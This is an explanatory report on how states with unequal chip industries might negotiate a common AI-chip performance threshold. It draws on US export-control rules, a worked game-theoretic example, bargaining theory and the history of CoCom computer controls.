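# Negotiating a common chip threshold among states with unequal chip industries

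## What a chip threshold is and which countries make the chips it would cover

A chip threshold is a level of computing performance above which a processor falls under a rule. The processors here are AI accelerators, or AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend series, which are designed for the parallel arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The United States already uses a threshold to decide which of these chips need an export licence. Some researchers and campaign groups have drafted treaties under which states would also limit or supervise the computing power available for advanced AI, but no treaty with a chip threshold is in force. If states negotiate one, they will start from very unequal industries. American firms design most of the leading chips, a handful of other countries supply the factories, memory and machine tools, and most states buy or rent all their AI computing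 from abroad.

Drafters of such treaties turn to hardware because chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, while software can be copied freely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, describes one common design. The parties first agree on a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. They then have to set a cutoff for which types of chip count towards it. Without this cutoff, the treaty would cover every phone and laptop, because ordinary processors can do the same arithmetic slowly, and inspectors would have to track billions of devices. If the cutoff were too high, a party could assemble the forbidden computing power from large numbers of chips just below it.

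A treaty can impose different duties on chips above the threshold. The lightest is declaration, which requires the owner to report how many covered chips it has and where they are. Monitoring is stricter. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider technically sufficient, officials track each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a supervised building, where inspectors, cameras and power measurements check what the chips are doing. If those checks leave doubt, the operator switches the chips off and inspectors verify that they stay off. A treaty can also limit how many chips a party makes or what it runs on them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and only two cap chip production.

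### Total processing performance

The usual measure for a threshold is total processing performance, or TPP. It comes from American export law, where the Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Department of Commerce, maintains the list of controlled goods. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

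TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). By industry convention this counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Twice the MacTOPS is therefore normally the TOPS or teraFLOPS figure on a data sheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, its TPP is the sum of theirs.

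Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. Its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. Stocks of chips can also be measured in H100-equivalents, so chips with a combined TPP of 15.8 million amount to 1,000 H100-equivalents.

The formula includes bit length because chips can trade precision for speed. The H100 runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the product of speed and bit length is about the same. On newer chips the product can differ between formats, and the highest one counts. Manufacturers often advertise rates for sparse matrices, which contain many zeros that the chip can skip. The TPP uses only the rate for dense matrices, which is often half the advertised one.

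TPP measures a chip's peak arithmetic but not how fast it fetches data from memory or exchanges data with other chips, both of which matter a great deal for running a finished model. The gap between peak arithmetic and capacity for running models appears to be growing. According to *AI chips*, a hardware dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its capacity for running AI agents, with memory and communication taken into account, grew 4.6-fold. A treaty threshold set only in TPP would be a better guide to how well a chip can train models than to how well it can run them.

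### The American threshold in force

American law adds a second measure, performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies (the pieces of silicon that carry its circuits). Only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

The two measures together define entry 3A090 of the American control list. A data-centre chip falls under the entry if it meets any one of these four conditions:

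| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the first threshold. To see what the density condition adds, suppose a maker split the H100 into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under 4,800, and a buyer could wire four of them together to recover most of the original capacity. But each quarter would still have a density of 19.4, so the second condition would cover it. The maker would have to shrink the pieces to a tenth of an H100, at about 1,580 TPP each, before neither condition applied.

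A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 on a die larger than 750 square millimetres still meets none of the four conditions. Designers do work to such limits. Epoch AI's *AI chip owners* describes several Nvidia and AMD products, including the H20, as designed around the American controls, and counts the vast majority of their sales as going to Chinese companies. Chips for uses other than data centres, such as gaming cards, are exempt below 4,800 TPP. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an accelerator, has a separate threshold in 3A090.c of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

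The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first version of the threshold in October 2022 and adjusted the parameters a year later. The most recent change was to the list of destinations. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, repealed a worldwide licence requirement that the government had never enforced. Exporters now need a licence for three groups of countries, one of which covers states under an American arms embargo and includes China. They also need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees an unacceptable risk of diversion, unless the buyer belongs to an American company and the exporter files reports. None of the changes listed in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) alters the performance numbers.

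The same rule also introduced a limit on aggregate capacity, like the compute threshold in a treaty. Chips now need a licence if they are bound for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or another embargoed state access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s. This limit depends on the chip threshold because it applies only to chips that 3A090 already covers.

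### Who makes the chips

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and no country is present in all of them. A few stages matter most for a chip threshold.

AI chips are designed largely by American companies. *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) tracks the flagship chips of four American companies, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and one Chinese company, Huawei. Nvidia alone accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip and also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory in a single unit. Koopmanschap and Barten name three producers of high-bandwidth memory: the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron. The Dutch company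 ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Japanese and American firms supply much of the other equipment, which is used to coat, etch, clean and inspect the wafers.

Companies in the chip supply chain often produce outside their home country, which complicates any promise a government might make about chips. Liu and Turobov link companies based in Switzerland to nine positions in the supply chain, but find only one on Swiss territory. They link companies based in Vietnam to one position, but find four on Vietnamese territory. Neither a company's home nor its place of production proves by itself that the government there has control. If the United States signed a treaty, it would bind Nvidia as a designer, but tracking the chips from the production line would require Taiwan's cooperation.

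The next table gives the TPP of some flagship accelerators, from the peak rates that their makers published.

| Country | Chip | Peak rate, trillion operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia Rubin | 35,000 at 4 bits | 140,000 |
| United States | Nvidia B300 | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 |
| South Korea | Rebellions Rebel-Quad | 2,000 at 8 bits | 16,000 |
| China | Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 at 16 bits | 12,800 |
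| China | Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 at 8 bits | 8,000 |
| Japan | Preferred Networks MN-Core 2 | 393 at 16 bits | 6,300 |
| Netherlands | Axelera Europa | 629 at 8 bits | 5,000 |

The table uses Nvidia's training rate for Rubin. Nvidia also quotes a rate of 50,000 for inference (running finished models), which would give a TPP of 200,000. All seven chips are above the main American threshold of 4,800, so a treaty that used that threshold would cover them all. A threshold of 20,000 would cover only the two Nvidia chips.

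Some of these makers sell very few chips, so performance per chip is a poor guide to the size of a maker's output. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the largest producer outside the United States, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028.

The stock of chips already in use is just as lopsided. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, from customs records and production data, that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for the rest of the world. Stanford HAI puts the total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. That figure dates quickly, because Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents by itself in the third quarter of 2026.

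These shares are estimates, and China's is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the computing power in the country. The shares also depend on how chips are assigned to countries. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but a company may put its data centres abroad. A treaty would have to specify whether a chip counts towards the state where it is located or the state where its owner is headquartered.

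### Denial rules and coverage rules

Entry 3A090 is a denial rule. It stops chips above the threshold from going to certain countries, or requires a licence for their sale, but does not limit how many of the same chips American companies install at home. The exporting state can adopt, tighten or relax such a rule without asking the receiving countries. In January 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agrees on common lists of arms and sensitive goods, also deals with export controls.

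A treaty to limit AI computing would need a coverage rule, which subjects every party's chips above the threshold to declaration, monitoring or limits. Each state has to consent to the rule and let others check what happens on its territory. Most of the evidence on how governments bargain over thresholds comes from export controls, where they argued about what other countries could buy, so it applies only partly to a treaty. An agreement can also combine the two kinds of rule. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the parties supervise their own chips and, by default, deny any transfer to a state outside the agreement.

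At a threshold of 4,800 TPP, an American-style denial rule restricts foreign buyers but not the 72% of computing power inside the United States. A coverage rule at the same threshold would fall mainly on the United States, where most of the chips to be declared and buildings to be inspected would be.

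## How a country's chip industry shapes the threshold it prefers

Under a coverage rule, every state's chips count. Because states own different chips, moving the threshold shifts the burden between them. A hypothetical example with three states illustrates this, using performance figures close to those of real chips and invented shares.

### A hypothetical example

The leader holds 60% of its computing power in chips of 36,000 TPP and 40% in older chips of 16,000. The follower holds 70% in its own chips, at 12,000, and 30% in imported chips of 16,000. The importer holds only chips of 16,000. The three states are considering thresholds of 20,000, 14,000 and 4,800, which would cover these shares of their computing power:

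| Threshold (TPP) | Leader | Follower | Importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 14,000 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 4,800 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose each state cares only about its relative position. Its score is the share of its rival's computing power that the treaty covers, minus the share of its own. The importer has no single rival, so its score uses the average share for the other two states. At a threshold of 14,000, the leader scores 30 − 100 = −70. With no treaty, every state scores zero.

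| Threshold (TPP) | Leader | Follower | Importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | −60 | 60 | 30 |
| 14,000 | −70 | 70 | −35 |
| 4,800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The follower does best at 14,000, which covers every chip the leader owns and none of the follower's own designs. The leader does best at 4,800 but only breaks even there, so it has no reason to sign. Their scores always add up to zero, so neither can gain unless the other loses.

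States negotiate limits because they also expect a shared gain, such as a lower risk of an AI catastrophe. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits the economist Thomas Schelling with recognizing that the parties share the benefits of cooperation but each wants the best position for itself. Adding half the average share covered to every state's score can represent the shared gain in the example. At a threshold of 14,000, the average is 77%, so each state gains 38 points.

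| Threshold (TPP) | Leader | Follower | Importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | −50 | 70 | 40 |
| 14,000 | −32 | 108 | 3 |
| 4,800 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Now 4,800 is the only threshold that leaves all three states better off than no treaty. The follower still has reason to argue for 14,000, where it would score 108 instead of 50. The follower would prefer 4,800 only if the common benefit were more than six times as large.

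A real leader might stay out of a treaty even with a threshold of 4,800, because it expects to win the race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an AI treaty as a two-player game. A player that is likely to win, values winning highly and sees little risk of catastrophe will refuse to join. But under plausible values for the prize and the risk, even a player with an 80% chance of winning can do better by joining.

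### Counting stocks, and a follower that catches up

The scores so far treat 1% of the follower's computing power as equal to 1% of the leader's, although the leader owns far more. Suppose instead that the world has 100 units of computing power, of which the leader owns 70, the follower 10 and the importer 20. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of how computing power is divided between the United States, China and everyone else. If the scores count units instead of shares, and the common benefit is half the units covered, the results are:

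| Threshold (TPP) | Leader | Follower | Importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | −21 | 63 | 42 |
| 14,000 | −20.5 | 113.5 | 63 |
| 4,800 | −10 | 110 | 70 |

The leader now rejects all three thresholds. At 4,800, the treaty covers every country's units in full, which means 70 units for the leader and 10 for the follower. The common benefit would have to be more than a fifth larger for the leader to gain from signing. The follower is nearly indifferent between the two lower thresholds. The two may therefore disagree about whether a threshold is fair even when they agree on the facts, because one looks at the number of units covered and the other at the share. A duty to declare a covered unit also burdens its owner much less than a limit on its use.

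Suppose instead that the follower catches up, with its own chips improving from 12,000 to 24,000 TPP, and that we again count shares. All three thresholds now benefit all three states. At 14,000 or 4,800, every state scores 50. At 20,000, the leader scores 32, the follower 12 and the importer 87. The leader and the follower therefore both want a lower threshold, while the importer argues for 20,000, which would exempt all its chips.

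Catching up in computing power could make a threshold easier to agree on but the treaty harder to enforce. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a pause in frontier AI development. In its main scenario, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, so the leader has time to notice cheating and respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These catch-up times are illustrative, since they depend on assumptions about how fast knowledge spreads from the leader to the follower. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American AI models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, close to the gap in Gan's scenario.

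### Denial rules and foreign availability

A denial rule does not limit the leader's own computing power, so the leader weighs the sales its firms lose under a lower threshold against the computing power the follower then has to do without. In the example, the follower makes chips of 12,000 TPP. If the leader blocks sales of all chips above 4,800, its firms lose the market between 4,800 and 12,000, where the follower can use its own chips instead. Raising the threshold to 12,000 recovers those sales and still withholds the chips of 16,000 and 36,000. If the follower's own chips later reach 20,000, the leader has the same reason to raise the threshold to 20,000.

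The leader's preferred threshold depends on the follower's best chip under either type of rule. The leader needs a coverage threshold low enough to include that chip, but gains little from setting a denial threshold below it.

American officials have reasoned this way in public. In July 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build "so they keep buying our chips" (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). A month later, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee on competition with China, proposed a "rolling technical threshold" for chip sales to China that would not depend on how good America's best chips were. It also proposed a limit on China's total computing power. The limit on the total matters because if China's factories cannot make enough chips, imports add to its computing power even when they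 are no better than its own.

Foreign availability is the legal term for what the follower can get elsewhere. American regulations in the eCFR set out four tests for it. The item must be available in fact, meaning the controlled country makes it or can get it from a third country. It must come from a source outside American jurisdiction. Its quality must be comparable, including performance, useful life and how easily the owner can maintain it. There must be enough of it to make the American control ineffective. If an item passes, the President can still keep the control on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to end the supply.

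Politicians often use the idea more loosely. President Trump defended sales of Nvidia's H20 by calling it an old chip and saying that Huawei had a similar one, in remarks quoted in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. But Huawei's output is only a small fraction of Nvidia's, so its chip could match the H20 in quality and still fall far short in quantity.

Foreign availability can also be hard to establish. In January 1996 the United States raised its licensing thresholds for high-performance computers, partly because a Stanford University study had concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) were already widely available and impossible to control, and that 7,000 would follow by 1997. Exporters could then sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in Russia and China without a licence. *Export Controls* (1998), a review by the General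 Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found no empirical evidence in the study that the machines were uncontrollable. Subsidiaries of American firms dominated the market abroad and had to follow American rules. Of the few foreign competitors, two Japanese firms reported no sales to countries such as Russia and China, and only a German one had clearly sold there. By then the number of export licences had fallen from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

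Denial rules can increase foreign availability over time. Export restrictions hurt at first because buyers cannot quickly approve new suppliers, but *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that they later encourage stockpiling, substitution and separate supply chains. A leader that sets a strict threshold may therefore have to raise it sooner. A coverage rule would not create this incentive among the parties, since it counts chips regardless of who made them. Foreign availability would matter to a treaty mainly when states outside it could supply the parties.

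### States that make the tools

A state that makes chipmaking tools, such as the Netherlands or Japan, buys most of its accelerators abroad, so a chip threshold affects its own computing power much as it affects an importer's. But a treaty could also restrict chipmaking machines to stop a party from equipping a secret factory, which would reduce the tool-making state's exports.

Rhodium Group's *Appendix Freeze in Place* (2022) estimated that the American controls of October 2022 would cost three American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, a combined $1.4 billion to $5.0 billion of the $15.6 billion in revenue they earned in China. The upper estimate is almost a third of their Chinese sales and about a tenth of their sales worldwide. A tool-making state that fears losses on this scale has reason to prefer rules on chips, which leave chipmakers free to buy machines. It also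 has reason to prefer that those rules require declarations rather than cap production, since a cap would reduce demand for tools as well.

Other parties may want the opposite, because only a few firms make the most advanced chipmaking tools and officials could monitor those firms more easily than thousands of data centres. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) finds that even the two countries producing frontier AI depend on foreign lithography and Taiwanese fabrication. A tool-making state could thus have more influence over a treaty than its small stock of chips would suggest, and could use that influence to ask for something in return.

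### What bargaining theory adds

Research on international cooperation helps explain why states might fail to agree on a threshold even when a treaty would benefit them all. Krasner, a political scientist who studied the rules for radio, satellites and telephone networks, found that states mostly disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no party can gain without another losing. The states in the example face the same kind of choice. With the common benefit included, moving the threshold from 4,800 to 14,000 gives the follower 58 points, but the leader loses 82 and the importer loses 47. Better information would not resolve the disagreement, because the states may understand the consequences and still want different thresholds.

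In the communications cases, power decided the outcome. States created common rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where none of them could settle the division alone, but not for broadcasting and remote sensing, where power was unequal and they disagreed on basic principles. Chips have features of both groups, because the United States can set a denial threshold alone, which reduces its need for a common rule, but cannot inspect Chinese data centres without China's consent.

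*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) examines how long such a dispute might last. It divides cooperation into two phases: states first bargain over which deal to adopt, and then each has to be kept from cheating on it. A bargaining problem exists when several enforceable deals would benefit all sides but the sides rank them differently. The example has no bargaining problem with its original common benefit, because only a threshold of 4,800 benefits everyone. If the common benefit is doubled, 14,000 also becomes acceptable to all, with scores of 7 for the leader, 147 for the follower and 42 for the importer, compared with 100 each at 4,800. A larger common benefit therefore makes a treaty more worthwhile but also gives the states more thresholds to disagree over.

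In practice the follower might hold out for 14,000 in either case, because it does not know how much the leader values the common benefit. Fearon models this kind of standoff as a war of attrition, in which each of two states waits for the other to give in. If they do not settle at once, the average delay is:

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x and y are what the two possible deals are worth to the first state, on a scale from 0 to 1, and c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal. The discount rate r measures how much less the states value future benefits than present ones. In Fearon's illustration, x is 1, y is 0, c₁ and c₂ are both 5, and r is 10% a year, which gives an average delay of one year. If r falls to 5%, the delay doubles. States that care more about the future find a deal easier to enforce, but they also have more to gain from holding out for better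 terms.

The model allows only two deals, although a threshold can be any number. This simplification matters less than it seems, because thresholds that include the same chips have the same effect. In the example, any threshold above 12,000 and up to 16,000 has the same effect as 14,000. When chips cluster around a few performance levels, a threshold halfway between two proposals may not be a real compromise.

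Fearon treats a state as more powerful when it loses less from having no deal. This favours a leader that can stay ahead without a treaty, and suggests that a follower holding out for 14,000 would probably fail. The same reasoning can lead a strong state to refuse any deal for a long time. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output, and that this gave the United States a bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". When the two countries later negotiated limits on strategic arms, in the SALT talks that ended in 1972, the main obstacles included which missiles would count and at what relative levels. States negotiating a chip threshold would face a similar dispute over which chips count.

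Cheating is the greater danger in some other settings. Drezner studied economic sanctions imposed jointly by several countries and concluded that they fail because of enforcement difficulties, not bargaining problems. Private firms evade the sanctions, or governments go back on their commitments. A denial rule shared among exporting states closely resembles such sanctions, so its record may be better evidence of how to keep allies in line than of how to agree on a number. Fearon also warns that serious negotiations tend to take place only where enforcement already looks possible. States that do not trust the available methods for monitoring chips may never start negotiating the threshold.

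*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers another explanation, based on monitoring. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they help its rival to attack or outcompete it. No deal is possible if deterring cheating takes more monitoring than a state can safely accept. Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War. Between the wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections, but not armies or air forces.

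AI chips are harder to monitor than warships because they are small and have mostly civilian uses. An article in War on the Rocks applies the same trade-off to AI, and adds that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity, which states racing for a lasting monopoly might not do. In the worked example, the trade-off counts against the threshold that otherwise looks best. At 4,800, inspectors would need access to all the computing power of all three states. At 20,000, they would inspect only the leader's newest chips, but only the leader would then expose its secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous where civilian firms own the sites and the press is free, so the same inspection could be more dangerous for one state than for another. The scores do not include this danger.

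### The objection that industry does not decide

This reasoning assumes that governments want what suits their chip industries. They may instead act on security fears, loyalty to allies or pressure from particular companies. Key chip-producing states take part in the current export controls, even though concern for sales alone would have given them good reason to stay out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) attributes their participation to shared concern about Chinese capabilities and to the politics of their alliances with the United States.

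Companies can also change a government's position on the threshold while what the country's industry can make stays the same. In April 2025 a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) raised concerns about reports that the Commerce Department had paused a plan to restrict the H20. The letter alleged that the pause was linked to a dinner at which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly promised President Trump more data centres in the United States.

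Missile defence offers stronger evidence, because the American government's internal debates are on record. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) follows the American position on anti-ballistic missiles before the 1972 treaty. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics would produce the better system, and in 1969 they wanted 12 sites. After the Senate approved the first phase only on a tie-breaking vote, they supported a low limit for both sides. When Congress later seemed willing to pay for four sites, the Defense Department asked for four American sites to every Soviet one. The treaty allowed two each. The preferred limit changed twice, even though American industry kept its advantage throughout.

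These cases show that industrial position alone is a poor guide to what a government will propose. But Laird and Packard were still comparing what each side would have under each limit, as the states in the worked example do; Congress changed the number of sites they expected to have. For chips, the relevant stock is likewise the one a government expects to build or buy, given its budgets, politics and access to foreign suppliers. Maurer also notes that states can seek an advantage through equal rules that limit a technology in which their rival is stronger. To identify such rules, a government has to look at both sides' industries.

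Coe and Vaynman also reply to explanations based on domestic politics. They argue that hawks can block agreements mainly because neither side will accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy them. If monitoring were safer, hawks would have a weaker case. Their argument explains why a treaty might fail, but not which threshold a state would ask for.

Security fears and alliances can be added to the example directly. A government that sees a greater risk of catastrophe gives more weight to the common benefit. An alliance changes whose coverage it counts as a gain. Suppose that the importer is allied with the leader and wants only the follower's chips covered, or is allied with the follower and wants only the leader's covered. With the original common benefit, its scores are:

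| The importer's alignment | 20,000 | 14,000 | 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40 | 3 | 50 |
| Allied with the leader | 10 | −32 | 50 |
| Allied with the follower | 70 | 38 | 50 |

The importer prefers a threshold of 4,800 when it is neutral or allied with the leader, and 20,000 when it is allied with the follower. It ranks 14,000 last in all three cases, because that threshold covers every chip the importer owns but leaves most of the follower's chips outside the treaty. Even an importer allied with the follower would therefore have reason to oppose 14,000, which is the follower's favourite threshold.

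## Computer thresholds negotiated by the United States, Japan and Western Europe before Wassenaar

From the 1950s to the early 1990s, the United States and its allies negotiated over how powerful a computer they could sell to the Soviet bloc. These talks are the closest precedent for a negotiated chip threshold because the allies had very unequal computer industries and needed one definition that all of them would apply. However, the resulting rules were still meant to deny computers to the Soviet bloc. They limited what the allies could sell, but did not require any ally to declare its own computers or let anyone inspect them.

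### CoCom's unanimity rule and exceptions

The allies negotiated in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in January 1950 and met in Paris. It eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They never signed a treaty. In *Export Controls—International Coordination*, Casey (2023) explains that each government wrote the agreed controls into its own law, and that all members had to consent to every change to the control lists.

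A member could ask to sell an embargoed item as a one-time exception, which also required unanimity. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for Congress, counted 1,087 requests in 1977. CoCom rejected only 31 of them, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. The United States made 419 of the requests itself, probably because its firms were the preferred or only suppliers of many computers. Computers accounted for at least half the value of approved exceptions every year from 1973 to 1977. If CoCom refused a request, a government could still declare the sale in its national interest and go ahead, but governments did this only about 12 times in 30 years.

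Unanimity favoured the members that wanted strict controls. Computers improved every year, so an unchanged limit covered more and more of the market, and any single member could block an increase by withholding consent. A treaty with a fixed TPP threshold would work the same way. Under a coverage rule, delay would hurt a following state, because its chips would improve until the threshold covered them too.

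### Britain and Germany object to the American definition of 1959

An early dispute appears in CoCom's *Coordinating Committee Record of Discussion on Item 1565* (1960), the minutes of a December 1959 meeting. The United States proposed a new technical definition of embargoed computers. Its delegate said that American firms had built more than 4,000 digital computers and that about two-thirds of them, by value, served military purposes. The Soviet Union had built only 400, so the delegate argued that it must be using most of them for its military too.

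Britain rejected the American text because it would have put business computers under embargo, and proposed a definition based on a cut-off date. The German delegate objected that the American text covered every type of computer Germany had made in the previous ten years, and that the British one did not suit countries that had started production later. The delegate suggested using operating speed instead. France asked why CoCom should embargo equipment less advanced than what the Soviet Union already had. The meeting ended with the old definition still in place, although the members agreed that it was unsatisfactory.

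The British and German objections fit what each country's industry made. But the German delegate also welcomed the American proposal, despite its effect on German machines, because customs and licensing officials could apply a precise definition. Italy, too, called a technical definition the most reasonable approach. Commercial interest explains the American position less well, since the country with the most computers to sell wanted the strictest rule. This may be partly because the United States had little trade to lose. Casey points out that it depended less than its European allies on exports in general and on trade with the Soviet bloc in particular.

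### Processing data rate and the talks of the 1980s

By the 1970s CoCom rated a computer's central processor by its processing data rate, measured in bits per second. In preparation for CoCom's 1974 review, President Nixon decided to raise the American limit for simplified exports from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. His decision memorandum is in a file released as the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976). Under the plan, CoCom would automatically approve a sale below the limit after 28 days if the exporting government vouched for the buyer, the seller visited the computer regularly and reported on its use, and the buyer promised peaceful use and access to the site. More powerful computers would need case-by-case review.

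The limits also had to give the allies a reason to stay in CoCom. According to the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*, the United States kept Britain in CoCom by letting it sell its slower computers to the East while strictly controlling sales of faster ones. As the worked example would lead us to expect, the United States set the limit above the products that an ally with a weaker industry most wanted to sell.

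The Office of Technology Assessment heard more mixed accounts when it interviewed officials and business people in 1979. Some French officials complained that members blocked a rival's sale until their own firms could make the same product. But French officials also criticised President Carter for refusing to let the American firm Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass, even though a French company then won the contract. The study traced Japan's cooperation to American military protection, Japan's disputes with the Soviet Union and strong domestic opposition to exporting anything of obvious military use.

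After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States stopped approving computer exports to the Soviet Union above the limits that required a CoCom review. It had already proposed new computer controls in 1978, and CoCom members were still negotiating over them in 1983. Root (1983), who had just resigned as head of the State Department's office for East-West trade, explained the delay to a Senate subcommittee that October in *U.S./European Economic Relations*. An informal working group had produced a combined draft in the spring, but over the summer the Defense Department failed to supply the technical advice that the State Department needed to take a position on it. The delay thus arose within the U.S. government, and differences between national industries cannot explain it.

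Root went further and called it largely untrue that the allies wanted to sell what the United States wanted to control. He said they mostly objected to vague proposals. In 1980 the United States asked for consultations on Soviet projects worth over $100 million in "defense priority industries". The allies replied that a sum of money was not a strategic criterion and that the industries were not properly defined. When the United States came back with three precisely defined items in metallurgy, the allies accepted them after some changes. Root had resigned over the Defense Department's conduct, so he had reason to blame it, and his testimony also includes evidence that the allies had commercial motives. After Washington denied licences to American firms, French and German companies took over contracts to equip a Soviet steel mill and an aluminium smelter.

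British politicians were more suspicious of American motives. In July 1984, six years after the American proposal, the trade minister Paul Channon told the House of Commons that the computer talks were still going on (Hansard, 1984). One member complained that the Americans "organise things to suit their own industry". Another said that the Pentagon published regular briefings on the talks so that American companies could comment, while British companies received nothing similar.

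Personal computers were making the lower limits impossible to enforce because manufacturers around the world sold millions of them through many shops and dealers. The US Commerce Department freed the first models, such as IBM's PC-XT, from export controls in January 1985. The American Institute of Physics reported that in 1989 Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher justified freeing more powerful desktop machines by pointing to 70 vendors outside the CoCom countries.

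In June 1990, CoCom switched to a new measure, composite theoretical performance, which is expressed in Mtops (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, *Building on the Basics*, 1995). It allowed for differences in word length, the number of bits a computer handles at once, much as TPP allows for the bit length of an operation. It could also rate small and large computers on one scale.

A much broader agreement soon followed. In January 1990 the members began reviewing all their controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, and the White House (1991) announced the result in May 1991. The National Academies found that the American plan for a shorter "core list" had been popular across Europe, and that Germany in particular saw the East as a possible market. Many Europeans still wanted to keep controls on very advanced technology. The larger change was that Europeans no longer expected the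 Warsaw Pact to invade. Demand for exports does not explain the timing of the agreement, because European industry had wanted Eastern customers for decades.

CoCom also took buyers' promises into account. Tech Monitor reported that when CoCom relaxed its computer limits during the review, it offered to consider more powerful systems for Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, which had agreed to prevent re-exports.

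### The United States and Japan define a supercomputer

Supercomputers had far fewer sellers. Japanese companies began to compete with American supercomputer makers in the early 1980s, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to control these exports jointly. At first they worked from an unpublished list of the ten or so most powerful machines. They added controls on a new machine if it exceeded 100 Mflops, or 100 million floating-point operations per second. Because the terms were secret, manufacturers came to think that licensing decisions were arbitrary and that Japanese producers did not have to meet similar standards.

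Goodman and colleagues record the following levels. Mflops and Mtops are roughly equivalent.

| Date | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 100 Mflops | Informal level for new machines |
| December 1988 | 160 Mflops | American proposal, equal to the peak speed of the Cray-1 supercomputer |
| January 1990 | 100, 150 and 300 Mflops | American proposal, with safeguards depending mainly on the destination |
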